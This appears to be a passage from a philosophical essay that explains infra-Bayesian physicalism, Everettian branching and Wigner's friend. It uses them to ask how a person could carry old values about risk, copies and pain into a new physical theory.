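Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to avoid having to translate values every time physical theory changes. They propose assigning value to the computations that physical processes carry out rather than to physical states. The multiplication 7 × 9 is the same computation whether a calculator consists of classical atoms or quantum fields. On this approach, a person's life is a very complicated program that runs on a long series of inputs, and an agent that cares only about its own experiences assigns utilities to the inputs its own program receives.

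To use such values, an agent must work out which computations the world runs. Kosoy and Appel define a procedure for this, the bridge transform, which starts from the agent's joint beliefs about physics and the results of computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the idea with the same multiplication. The world has run the computation 7 × 9 if and only if something in the physical world depends on the answer, as it does when someone has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each plan by the distribution under which the plan does worst.

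*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies this to a simple agent that records its observations on a memory tape. The agent and its surroundings follow the Schrödinger equation without collapse. The paper assumes the Born probabilities for each measurable quantity rather than deriving them, but it assumes nothing about how the results for different quantities are correlated.

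In this model, the world can run several copies of the agent with different memories, as the Everett interpretation implies. But according to the review, it runs only some of the branches. The highest probability the agent assigns to no copy seeing a result is close to 1 if the Born rule makes that result very unlikely, and close to 0 if the rule makes it very likely. The copies that run should therefore see ordinary statistics.

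The model agrees less closely with ordinary decision theory. A plan's expected loss can differ from what someone who believes in collapse would calculate. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best plans by either calculation do about equally well in the long run. But if the first observation permanently confines the agent to one part of the possibilities, the model typically gives the better branches more weight than the Born rule does. Death is permanent, so the long-run result doesn't show that the patient should value her treatment at 90.

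The paper also describes a case where even a person who weighs results in the ordinary way has to change her choice. In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the laboratory as a whole. Suppose the friend wants Wigner to see a particular result. If her measurement doesn't collapse the state, its parts can still interfere, so the best plan differs from the one she would choose if she believed in collapse. She can have the same values and use the same rule for risk whether or not she believes in collapse, but her prediction of what Wigner will see changes. Everyday choices aren't affected because decoherence suppresses the interference.

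As a restatement of human values, the approach includes at least two contestable judgements. The first is that utility depends on which computations run, not on how many times each one runs. An exact copy of a life therefore adds nothing, a view Kent called replication futility. The second, in the original version, is that running more computations never makes things worse. An agent that follows this rule could never regard an additional life as a loss, however much suffering the life contained. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the definitions to remove this requirement, but according to the review, someone still needs to check the quantum results under the new version.

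The patient would also have to say which computations count as a cure, pain or a good life. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that translating more traditional values into this form can be difficult. If she managed it, she might not have to translate them again when physicists replaced quantum mechanics. But she would face the difficulty of the original ontological crisis at the start.

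### Where no translation decides

The right end of the four-square corridor was also the square three steps from the left end, but in the five-square corridor these are different squares. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly stand at the right end, though he can just about imagine someone defending the square before it. The agent's goal alone did not determine which description mattered, because the one square it had wanted fitted both.

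Branching also separates two features of risk. In a world with one future, a death with a chance of 0.1 would probably never happen. On a branch of weight 0.1, the number is the same but the death does happen. When the patient accepted a small risk, she may have been responding to the low number or to the thought that probably nobody would die. A translation that matches predictions keeps the number but loses the likelihood that nobody dies.

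She can look for cases in her old life that had one of these features without the other, such as road traffic, where each driver's risk is small but some injuries are practically certain. Her attitude to such cases is evidence about which feature mattered to her, so her old values can still help her decide.

Some questions have no such precedent. Nobody with one future had to decide whether an exact repetition of a whole life adds value. Ann, who may lose a quantum lottery for a painkiller, never had to consider whether relief for a woman in another branch, whose past was the same as hers until last week, is partly relief for her. Her old preferences were about a single later Ann, who would remember her past and be the only person who did. Two people who had the same preferences before they heard of branching could answer these questions differently without either of them mistranslating their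 old values.

They would be making new value judgements, though the tests still limit their choices. Ann may decide that her counterpart's relief counts half as much as her own, scaled by the weight of the branch where it occurs. But she cannot usefully count it once for every branch where her counterpart feels it, because there is no definite number of those branches.
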